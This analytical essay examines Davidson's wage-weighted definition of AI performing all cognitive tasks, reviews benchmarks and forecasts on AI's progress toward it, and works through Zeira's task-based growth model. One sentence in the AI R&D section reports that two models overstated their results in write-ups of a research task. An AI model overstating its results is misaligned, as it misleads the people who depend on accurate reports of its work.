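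Davidson wanted a number for what all AI systems together can do across all cognitive work. Test scores don't provide one, because a test usually measures how one system does at something narrow. He borrowed an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising flood. In Davidson's version, each region's area is proportional to what people earned from that work in 2020, and his number is the percentage of the land under water.

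Still, he has only limited trust in the percentage and warns that such measures carry "some risk of involving made-up concepts derived from a growth model".

### New tasks

AI that can do everything on the 2020 list may be unable to do work that appears later. Davidson replies in the *Takeoff speeds report* that an apparently new task is often a new use for an old one. A social media manager, for instance, writes advertisements, answers customers and guesses what the public will like, and people did all of those things in 1990. In his simulation, the tasks AI can't do become more important as the others become abundant, and he uses this to represent new jobs. He treats new ways of working that AI makes possible as AI doing more of the tasks it has already taken over. He adds that the threshold for AGI should include any tasks that have appeared by the time AI reaches it.

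That last addition means the list is no longer the one from 2020, so nobody can estimate how hard it is to reach 100% without first guessing what people will be doing when AI gets there. Davidson himself isn't fully satisfied with the reply and says the objection makes the percentage seem "less useful and meaningful".

A better reply, at least for the 100% threshold, is that learning a new job is itself a cognitive task. In 2020, employers paid both trainees and experienced staff whose jobs had changed while they learned unfamiliar work. AI that matched professionals at learning new jobs could therefore pick up new tasks about as well as people could. I think this reply works as long as learning counts as a task in its own right, though someone who compiled the list from job descriptions might easily leave it out. The reply doesn't work for lower thresholds, because AI that could do 60% of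 the work of 2020 might be able to do much less of the work of 2035.

### The cost of running the AI

Davidson leaves running costs out of the definition because chips are cheap to rent. An A100 cost about $1 an hour, so the ten needed to match a brain would cost about $10 an hour, much less than most professionals in rich countries earn.

This assumes that the AI uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Elsewhere in the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guesses that the first AGI might be 10 or 100 times less efficient, perhaps even worse. At the same chip prices, it would then cost $100 to $1,000 an hour, and at $1,000 people would be cheaper for almost everything.

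However, they wouldn't stay cheaper for long if progress continued at the rates he cites. Computing power per dollar was doubling about every two and a half years, and the efficiency of AI software about every year. Together, these rates would cut the cost tenfold in a little over two years and a hundredfold in under five, though heavy demand for chips could push prices back up. So his reply holds over a decade but could be wrong for the first few years, and he expects the whole transition from 20% to 100% to take only about three years.

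The word "readily" may also bring cost back into the definition. An organisation could hardly profit from rearranging its work around an AI that cost more than its staff, so under a strict reading of the profit condition, such an AI wouldn't count.

### Measuring the share

Davidson agrees that nobody can measure the percentage precisely. In principle, researchers could list each person's work tasks and what they earn for them, then judge whether AI could do each task after a limited amount of engineering. They would have to make many arbitrary decisions, but he thinks they could still reach rough conclusions, and economists have already tried to measure similar things. He writes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that if even this fails, a sceptic can treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale from present-day AI to AGI.

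Rough measurement is reasonable, but falling back on an arbitrary scale concedes too much. There would be no reason to think that 20% on such a scale is worth $10 trillion, and an economist couldn't use it in a growth model.

The two ends of the scale are easier to check than the middle. In 2023, estimates of the AI industry's annual revenue ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, while 1% of tasks was worth $500 billion. Davidson inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks. This is only suggestive, since AI may be able to do work that no firm has given it yet. At the top of the scale, a critic can refute the claim that AI performs every cognitive task by finding one substantial kind of paid remote work that professionals still do better.

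### Jobs that don't divide into tasks

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Davidson's measure as the percentage of "all human jobs" that AI can do, but the measure is based on tasks. If AI could do a fifth of the work in every job, it would score 20% even though it couldn't do any whole job.

Some jobs may not divide into tasks at all. A secretary who books the director's flights has also learned from answering the phone that the director hates early mornings. A program that only books flights wouldn't have this information. Davidson accepts the point, and in the forum post he describes the tasks in a job as "interconnected in a messy way", with everything set up for one person who knows the full context. Firms can reorganise the work so that a machine can do part of it, but this typically takes decades. He also cites a 2018 study by Erik Brynjolfsson,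 which found that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but all the tasks in only a few, and that firms usually have to redesign jobs to get the benefit.

The best reply is that "readily" already covers this. If a firm couldn't separate the bookings from the phone calls within a year, an AI that can only make bookings can't readily do that part of the job, so it doesn't count towards the AI's percentage. At 100% the problem goes away because the AI can also answer the phone, so nobody has to divide the job.

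This solves the problem with the 100% threshold but makes lower percentages less informative. AI that could readily do 20% of tasks might have to be almost as capable as AI that could do all of them. The percentage could therefore stay low for years and then rise suddenly, which is one of Davidson's reasons for thinking the transition could be fast.

The same AI would also score a higher percentage in an economy that had already automated a lot, because automating one task often standardises the work around it and so makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate. Once an insurer has put its claims into a standard digital form for one program, a second program can use the same form. Davidson agrees with this objection as well, but leaves the effect out of his model because his other uncertainties are much larger.

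### Work that people want from a person

Computers have played chess better than the world champion for decades, but people still pay to watch other people play. A parishioner who wants to confess to a priest, or a dying patient who wants a nurse to sit by the bed, would not accept a machine that said the same words.

In the forum post, Davidson expects that decisions made by AI "will feel creepy and weird to many people", and that they would resist letting it run the government. He treats this as a reason people might be slow to use AI that is already capable enough. That reluctance could fade as people get used to the technology. Chess fans' preference for human players seems less likely to fade, because they are paying for a contest between people.

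We could define each task by its result. A chess player's task would then be to find good moves, which AI can do, and the audience's preference for human players would affect demand, not whether AI can perform the task. But this definition is hard to reconcile with Davidson's requirement that using AI be profitable. If nobody would buy a ticket to watch a machine play, AI can't readily perform the task in his sense, however good its moves are. Under his conditions, AI may therefore never perform literally 100% of cognitive tasks.

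The word "practically" allows for work that customers want a human to do, if such work made up only a small part of what people earned in 2020. It probably did, since most people who hire a translator or a tax adviser want a good translation or a correct tax return and don't much care who produces it. Such work is a bigger problem for the forecast of rapid growth than for the definition. If AI made most other things cheap, people might spend much more of their income on human services, and the 2020 weights wouldn't reflect that.

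## How close is AI to performing every cognitive task?

In 2023, Davidson inferred from the AI industry's revenue that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, and researchers now have better ways to estimate the share. AI now matches professionals on most short, clearly specified office tasks, and it completes about one in six whole freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. It does worse when the work calls for judgement. These results can't be combined into a single update of Davidson's percentage, because some measure what AI can do and others measure what people use it for.

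### Grading finished work

One method is to give the same task to an AI and a professional and have an expert compare the results. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), works this way. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% against professionals in December 2025. In the benchmark's updated results, the top model scored roughly 74%, counting ties, so graders still preferred the professional's work about a quarter of the time. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and the current figure is probably higher.

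In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but high scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over a profession from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. For example, a GDPval-like task for an editor would be to cut an article according to instructions, after somebody else has decided that it is worth publishing.

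The Remote Labor Index uses larger units of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from real freelance assignments, such as architectural drawings, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the 240 projects cover 23 fields, took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each. People compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

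The best AI scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the top score as 16.1%.) Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which may well score higher.

One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version was far better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An automated judge easily misses such flaws because it would have to open the 3D file and look around to find them. When the Center for AI Safety tried such a judge, it passed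 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%.

A score of 74% on one benchmark is consistent with 16% on another, because a project fails if any important part of it fails. If an AI gets each step of a ten-step project right 83% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete only about 16% of such projects. Davidson counts the smallest subtasks, so the share of tasks AI can perform could be well above its automation rate. But a professional who got one step in six wrong would soon lose clients, so an AI with that error rate might not count as performing those steps.

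The project fees also give a rough idea of whether using the AI would pay, which is part of what Davidson means by "readily". Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent the full budget every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950 in computing, well over the average fee, and someone would still have to pick out the acceptable ones. Most projects probably cost less than the limit, and a sensible client would use AI only for the kinds of project it does well. Still, the share of this work that AI could readily do in July was probably below 16%.

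In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) test AI models on difficult work in 11 fields, including chip design, law and trading. The best model scored 12% in November 2026. They think it is a mistake to build a general benchmark around each sector's share of GDP, and they chose these fields because they expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few fields that can make good use of the strongest models. Their choice of fields makes sense for predicting where AI companies will earn money, but it leaves out government, insurance and real estate, where people also do a great deal of paid cognitive work.

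### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which a model should succeed half the time. The time the AI itself takes doesn't matter. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

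P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k were 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 10-hour tasks, about 98% of one-hour tasks and 9% of 400-hour tasks.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. At that pace, it would reach a working year in about 20 months.

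The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

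METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have answers that a computer can mark, so a week-long horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any week of office work. METR compares its horizons with what a new hire or outside contractor could do in that time, because an experienced employee already knows the project and would be faster.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between these tasks and ordinary work. He estimated METR horizons from models' scores on other tests and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on his extrapolation, but OpenAI has also reported a gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time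 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI said in a November post that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

Time horizons have a more basic problem as a way to estimate the share of all cognitive tasks AI can perform. On the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer weren't harder for AI. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. An AI could have a one-year time horizon in software and still fail at some twenty-minute jobs, which would keep its share of cognitive tasks below 100%.

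### What people use AI for

For its Economic Index, Anthropic sorts real conversations with its Claude models by work task and calculates each occupation's "observed exposure", the share of its tasks that people already do with Claude. In January 2026 it found over 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, though the ten most common made up 24% of conversations.

A task counts as exposed in these records even if most people in the occupation still do it by hand, so exposure is a long way from automation in Davidson's sense. People also often stay involved when they use AI. In just over half of the January conversations on Claude.ai, the user was learning, getting feedback or working through a task with Claude. Full delegation was more common among firms that connect their own software to the model. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), conversations about work from the best-paid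 third of occupations had about one and a half times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third. If people guide the AI more in the most valuable work, a simple count of conversations overstates how much of that value AI produces by itself.

In other ways the records understate what AI can do. They cover only one company's products, and they can't include work that AI could do but nobody has asked it to do.

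For the June report, Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than "theoretical exposure", a common rating of which tasks a language model could in principle do. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within 12 months. The respondents aren't typical workers, since about 30% have computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work AI can already do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did, and often said AI lacks judgement and context. These experienced workers may be defending their own importance, but they also know parts of the job that beginners haven't encountered yet.

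### Rating lists of tasks

Researchers can also have people judge AI on a list of work tasks, usually O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gathered over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 O*NET tasks that involve text and that language models could attempt. They tested whether AI suddenly masters a narrow group of tasks, like a crashing wave, or improves on most tasks at once, like a rising tide, and found little evidence of crashing waves.

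The study bears on Davidson's forecast that AI will go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. Broad improvement can still be fast, and if AI is close to the professional standard on many tasks at the same time, it could pass that standard on all of those tasks within a short period. But the study covers only tasks that suit a language model, so it provides little evidence about how long other tasks will take.

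| Method | What it measures in Davidson's terms |
|---|---|
| GDPval | Can perform, when someone else has specified the task |
| Remote Labor Index | Can perform whole projects, with some evidence on whether AI can do so readily |
| METR's time horizons | Can perform half the time, mostly in software |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Already in use for part of the task, often alongside a person |
| Ratings of O*NET tasks | Can perform, in the judgement of workers, for written tasks |

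None of these shows how much work AI has automated. That would require measuring how much of each task people still do, across whole occupations.

### A near-perfect test score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch later tested the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and five other models on work from its own office. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

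So AI can solve almost all of an organisation's hardest mathematics problems without being able to do the organisation's ordinary work. Davidson's weighting of tasks by wages makes the difference even larger. If solving such problems accounted for one ten-thousandth of all wages, an AI that solved every one would add only 0.01 percentage points to the total.

Scores can also depend heavily on how testers connect the model to the test. OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The model got only 62.7% with the standard setup, and the higher score required OpenAI's own software for preserving its reasoning from one step to the next (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). The lower score is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher one is arguably better for Davidson's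 purposes because his definition gives organisations up to a year to adapt their work to the AI.

### The hardest cognitive tasks

AI has made its most impressive progress in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

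The same autumn, AI did poorly on an AI research task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models hadn't seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

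This contrast may be partly due to how quickly a model's answers can be checked. According to Newsroom America, developers have improved models at mathematics and coding by rewarding correct solutions, which a computer can check. This is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a direction for research. A new training method does eventually produce a measurable result, but each attempt takes time and money.

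METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

A model that can't do all of a researcher's job can still make the researcher faster. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't properly check the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't mean that AI performs every research task, because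 research would also go twice as fast if AI made half of the work instantaneous and people did the other half at their old speed.

### Forecasts of the date

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when AI will perform all cognitive tasks, partly because they are forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. In October, The Free Press Journal reported a forecast by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, and in November Digg reported one by his co-founder Shane Legg. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained why he changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later date in a debate that Patel published two weeks afterwards.

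| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What AI must be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg | 25 November 2026 | The kinds of cognitive things people can typically do | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
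| Patel | 13 November 2026 | Match the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The first four forecasts define AI by what it can do, while Erdil's is about the work machines take over. None matches Davidson's definition exactly. Legg's "minimal AGI" could fall short of it, since most people can't do most professionals' jobs. AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would far exceed the professional standard, though it might still be too expensive or awkward for firms to use. Full automation, if Erdil means it literally, also includes physical work and requires people to use the AI.

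Legg and Erdil could therefore both be right, if AI with ordinary human abilities arrived in 2027 and took until 2040 to replace everyone. The AI Futures Project and Erdil disagree more deeply. Erdil gives only about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI will improve itself so rapidly that it becomes better than any human expert. The AI Futures Project thinks it considerably more likely that AI of roughly that standard will arrive before 2028.

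The project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, while Patel was persuaded largely by AI's progress in mathematics. That progress shows that AI can go from weak to superhuman in a difficult field within a couple of years. It is weaker evidence about management or research strategy, where no one can check a model's answers overnight.

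## How does Zeira's model lead from automated tasks to faster growth?

To turn a forecast of when AI will do all cognitive work into a forecast of GDP, we need a model of how tasks add up to output. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had in mind the model from *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998), in which the economist Joseph Zeira tried to explain why some countries stay so much poorer than others. He considered inventions that let a firm use less labour but require more capital. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace this kind of model back to Champernowne, who in 1961 used tasks to explain where an economy's production function comes from. To describe growth, Zeira put the tasks into a model in which wages and the capital stock change over time.

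### From tasks to a production function

The economy in the model has to complete many tasks to produce anything. People do each task until someone invents a machine for it, and from then on capital can do it instead. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give a simplified version:

Y = A × X₁^α₁ × X₂^α₂ × … × Xₙ^αₙ

X₁ is the quantity of the first task, and its exponent α₁ measures how important the task is. The exponents add up to 1. One unit of labour produces one unit of any task that people still do, and one unit of capital produces one unit of any automated task. Multiplying the tasks together means the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.

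Suppose there are four equally important tasks, so that every exponent is ¼, and machines do three of them. Firms get the most output by spreading their capital evenly over the three automated tasks, K/3 to each, and putting all their workers on the fourth. Output is then

Y = A × (K/3)^¼ × (K/3)^¼ × (K/3)^¼ × L^¼

The three capital terms combine into K^¾, multiplied by a constant. The same thing happens with any number of tasks. Each automated task gets a fixed fraction of the capital and each remaining task gets a fixed fraction of the labour, so the exponents of the automated tasks add up to a single exponent on K. If a is the share of tasks that machines do, counting each task by its importance, then, leaving out the constant,

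Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

This is the standard production function for capital and labour, except that the exponent on capital, a, is the share of tasks that are automated. The standard version fixes the exponent at about one third, but here it rises whenever machines take over another task. In a competitive economy, a is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and workers receive the remaining 1 − a.

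### The multiplier

Suppose the population is constant and people invest a fixed share of output in new machines. Output then grows at the rate of productivity growth, gA, plus a times the growth rate of capital.

Capital can't outgrow output forever. If it did, investment would shrink relative to the stock of machines, and the growth of capital would slow down. If capital grew more slowly than output, investment would become large relative to the stock, and its growth would speed up. In the long run, both therefore grow at the same rate g, which has to satisfy g = gA + a × g. Solving for g gives

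g = gA / (1 − a)

This is the growth rate of output per person. (With a growing population, output per person still grows at this rate, and total output grows faster.)

Dividing by 1 − a multiplies the effect of a productivity improvement. When productivity improves by 1%, output rises by 1%. People invest part of the extra output, and eventually the capital stock is also 1% larger, which raises output by another a%. Part of that increase is invested in machines too, which adds a²%, and so on. The total is 1 + a + a² + …, which equals 1/(1 − a). If machines do a third of the tasks, each 1% improvement eventually raises output by 1.5%. If they do three quarters, it raises output by 4%, because each round of new machines is less limited by a shortage of workers.

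| Automated share, a | Multiplier | Long-run growth if gA = 1% | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 67% |
| 3/4 | 4 | 4% | 25% |
| 9/10 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 29/30 | 30 | 30% | 3% |

In the bottom row, growth reaches the 30% threshold although people still do one task in thirty and productivity improves no faster than before.

But these are long-run rates, and growth can take a very long time to reach them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the US economy with investment at 20% of GDP, capital worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of that capital wearing out each year. If machines did 29 of every 30 tasks in an economy with those figures, growth would start at about 4% a year and take more than 120 years to reach 15%. Growth of 30% requires each dollar of capital to produce more than four times as much as it does now, and productivity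 growth of 1% a year raises that output slowly.

### When machines are worth using

The automated share in the formula counts only the tasks that machines actually do, and firms use a machine only if it costs less than the workers it replaces. A firm will pay $30,000 a year for a machine to replace a worker who earns $50,000, but not one who earns $5,000. *Workers, machines, and economic growth* used this to explain the gap between rich and poor countries. Only countries that are already productive adopt labour-saving inventions, and doing so makes those countries even more productive.

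The same cost comparison determines how much a firm immediately gains by automating. If a machine does a task at half the cost of a worker, moving 1% of the economy's tasks from people to machines raises output by about 0.7%. The gain is the share of tasks moved multiplied by the natural logarithm of the cost ratio. If the machine costs the same as the worker, the immediate gain is zero, and any benefit has to come later, as machines improve or become more numerous.

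Automation also raises wages in the model, because an extra hour of the remaining work becomes more valuable when machines increase the output of the automated tasks. Higher wages then make it worth buying some machines that used to be too expensive. *Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira, 2006) builds a theory of industrialisation on this feedback. In the theory, an economy productive enough to pay high wages keeps mechanising, while a less productive one stops partway or never starts. Monopolies slow the process because they take income that would otherwise have gone into wages.

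Extending this argument, Trammell and Korinek conclude that if someone can build a machine that does all of a person's work, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying, even if it never gets cheaper. Full automation therefore doesn't strictly require a breakthrough in AI, though without one it could take a very long time.

Davidson's definition leaves out the cost of running the AI, but in Zeira's model that cost determines whether the share of automated tasks, a, changes, and therefore whether growth changes.

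### When machines do everything

As a approaches 1, the exponent on labour approaches zero, and the production function becomes

Y = A × K

Workers no longer appear in it. Doubling the number of machines now doubles output, instead of raising it by about 26% as it does when a is one third. The multiplier formula stops working, since 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no finite total, so the growth rate has to come from the way capital builds up. Each year people invest a share s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out. The capital stock therefore grows at

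g = s × A − δ

and so does output, if A stays the same. A now has a concrete meaning. It is the value of what a dollar of capital produces in a year or, in Trammell and Korinek's description, how many machines a machine can build per year.

If A is also rising, growth is gA + sA − δ, which increases every year. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" growth explosion, meaning that the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at any given date. Davidson instead defines explosive growth by a threshold of 30% a year, and an economy could be in a Type I explosion for a century without getting near that rate.

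Jones and Tonetti's figures show how this could happen. If capital is worth 2.5 years of output, a dollar of capital goes with 40 cents of output a year, so A is 0.4. With 20% of output invested and 5% of capital wearing out, growth is

0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3% a year

which is roughly how fast the world economy grows already. Machines could do every task there is, and the growth rate would barely change.

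For growth to reach 30%, sA has to be 35%, so with the same investment rate A has to be 1.75. A dollar of capital would have to produce its own value in about seven months, instead of two and a half years. If A stayed at 0.4, people would have to invest 87.5% of everything they produced to grow that fast.

Rising productivity would eventually get growth to 30%, and how soon depends heavily on the rate. If A started at 0.4 and rose by 1% a year, growth would take about 145 years to reach the threshold. With A rising by 5% a year it would take 27 years, and with 10% about 12. (AI research could itself speed up the rise in A, but that is a separate mechanism.)

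### How cheap a machine worker would have to be

The figure of 0.4 describes today's capital, which has people working with it. After full automation, A would depend on how much it costs to build a machine that can replace a person. The model is simple enough that we can calculate A from that cost.

Suppose that each worker produces $100,000 a year with $250,000 of capital. Existing equipment does a third of the tasks, and people do the other two thirds. Engineers then invent a machine that can do any worker's job, physical work included, and sell it for $100,000. An investor with $300,000 would do best to spend $100,000 on ordinary equipment and $200,000 on two machine workers. Compared with one of today's workers and their equipment, this workshop has twice as much labour and 40% as much equipment. It produces

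$100,000 × 2^(2/3) × 0.4^(1/3) ≈ $117,000 a year

or 39 cents for each dollar of capital. That is almost the same as today, and growth would be 2.8%. The same calculation with other prices gives much higher rates:

| Price of a machine that replaces one worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth from building more machines |
|---|---|---|
| $195,000 | $0.25 | 0% |
| $100,000 | $0.39 | 2.8% |
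| $50,000 | $0.62 | 7.4% |
| $25,000 | $0.98 | 15% |
| $10,500 | $1.75 | 30% |

So a machine that replaces a worker would have to cost about a tenth of what the worker produces in a year. If people invested 40% of output instead of 20%, a price of about $30,000 would be low enough. If the capital wore out at 20% a year, which may be more realistic for computer chips than 5%, the price would have to fall to about $6,200.

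Firms would start buying the machines long before that. In this economy, capital earns about 13% a year before wear and tear, so a $500,000 machine has to bring in about $67,000 a year, which is what a worker earns. At any price below $500,000, some firms would gain by replacing people. So at prices between $10,500 and $500,000, AI could do every job and make a profit for its owners while growth stayed below 30%. Above $195,000, the machines would wear out faster than they could pay for their own replacements, so they couldn't keep the economy growing by themselves.

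Zeira derived a similar condition in 2006. In that model, overall productivity is constant, and machines for the hardest jobs, such as a chief executive's, are extremely expensive. Growth continues forever only if productivity is high enough relative to the average cost of the machines and people's impatience to consume. Otherwise, growth gradually stops while people are still doing some of the tasks.

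The table's obvious weakness is that it holds technology fixed. A world that could build a general-purpose machine worker for $100,000 would probably build a cheaper one a few years later. If the price halved every two years, it would fall from $100,000 to $10,500 in less than seven years. The calculation is better evidence about the order of events. Machines can take over all the work some time before growth reaches 30%, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly the machines get cheaper.

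### Is the result robust?

In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek say the link between automated production and much faster growth is robust. It holds under almost any standard assumptions, even if people still do all the research.

The argument doesn't require people to stop working. If machines and people are perfect substitutes, output is AK + BL, where K is capital, L is labour, and A and B are what a unit of each produces. People can go on producing BL, but AK grows with every round of investment and soon becomes much larger. Substitution doesn't have to be perfect, either. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour stays above 1, a growing stock of machines can keep raising output without being held back by a shortage of labour.

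Automation should also make A rise faster by changing what inventors choose to work on. While labour is scarce, the most profitable inventions are usually those that make workers more productive. Once machines can do the workers' jobs, improving the machines is more profitable. This is the best reason to expect growth to reach 30% sooner than the 145 years calculated by assuming that A rises by only 1% a year.

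Automation might also change how much people save. It moves income from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more, though in some models retired people own most of the capital and spend it quickly. Trammell and Korinek show that when A keeps rising, people with ordinary preferences wouldn't cut their saving fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

They mention only in passing that growth needn't be rapid if saving is negligible or A is very low, but this exception deserves more attention. In the table above, growth is only 2.8%, even though saving is ordinary and a machine that replaces a worker costs a single year's output, which seems reasonable. "Robustly higher" fairly describes growth once the machines are cheap or getting cheaper quickly, but it isn't a prediction of 30% growth.

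Natural resources also limit growth. Machines can't make more land, and if land and other resources account for a fixed 5% of income, the automated share can rise only to 95%. The multiplier is then 20 instead of 1.5, so with productivity growth of 1% a year, long-run growth is 20%. Trammell and Korinek say that when the resource share is this small, the difference from the unlimited case is a technicality, and they note that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. For most purposes they are right, since growth of 20% would transform the world. But it is below the threshold Chow and colleagues use, and it wouldn't keep rising unless productivity growth did.

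Growth also depends on which goods the machines can make. Suppose they can build more machines without help, but consumer goods still take some human work. In a special case that Trammell and Korinek describe, consumption then grows at a fixed fraction of the rate at which the number of machines grows, and workers keep a constant share of the income from making consumer goods. If that fraction is one third, 30% annual growth in the number of machines leads to 10% annual growth in consumption.

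The economist William Nordhaus proposed several signs that would precede an acceleration in growth, including a rising growth rate and a rapidly rising share of information technology in the capital stock. Trammell and Korinek find that these signs are still absent in data up to 2025. That isn't surprising, since machines are nowhere near doing all the work, but it means the support for the result comes almost entirely from theory.

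### Why past automation didn't speed up growth

US growth has been steady at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), even though machines have been taking over people's work since the industrial revolution. If a larger automated share means faster growth, growth should have risen over that period. Capital's share of income has also been fairly stable. The economist Nicholas Kaldor drew attention to both regularities in the mid-twentieth century, and Aghion and colleagues concede that Zeira's model contradicts them.

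The size of the contradiction depends on how much automation there has been. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, a measurement they call heroic. By this estimate, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. With productivity growth of 1%, Zeira's formula implies growth of 1.5% a year in 1950 and 5.3% in 2023, and a rise in capital's share of income to 81%. Capital's actual share rose from 35% to 42%. Even if the true increase in automation was half as large as ChatGPT estimated, the formula would imply a capital share of 57% in 2023.

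The model could still be consistent with steady growth if productivity growth happened to slow as automation advanced. A fall in gA from 1.3% to 0.4% would have kept growth at 2% throughout. The stable capital share is harder to reconcile with the model, because capital's share in the model depends only on how many tasks machines do, not on productivity growth.

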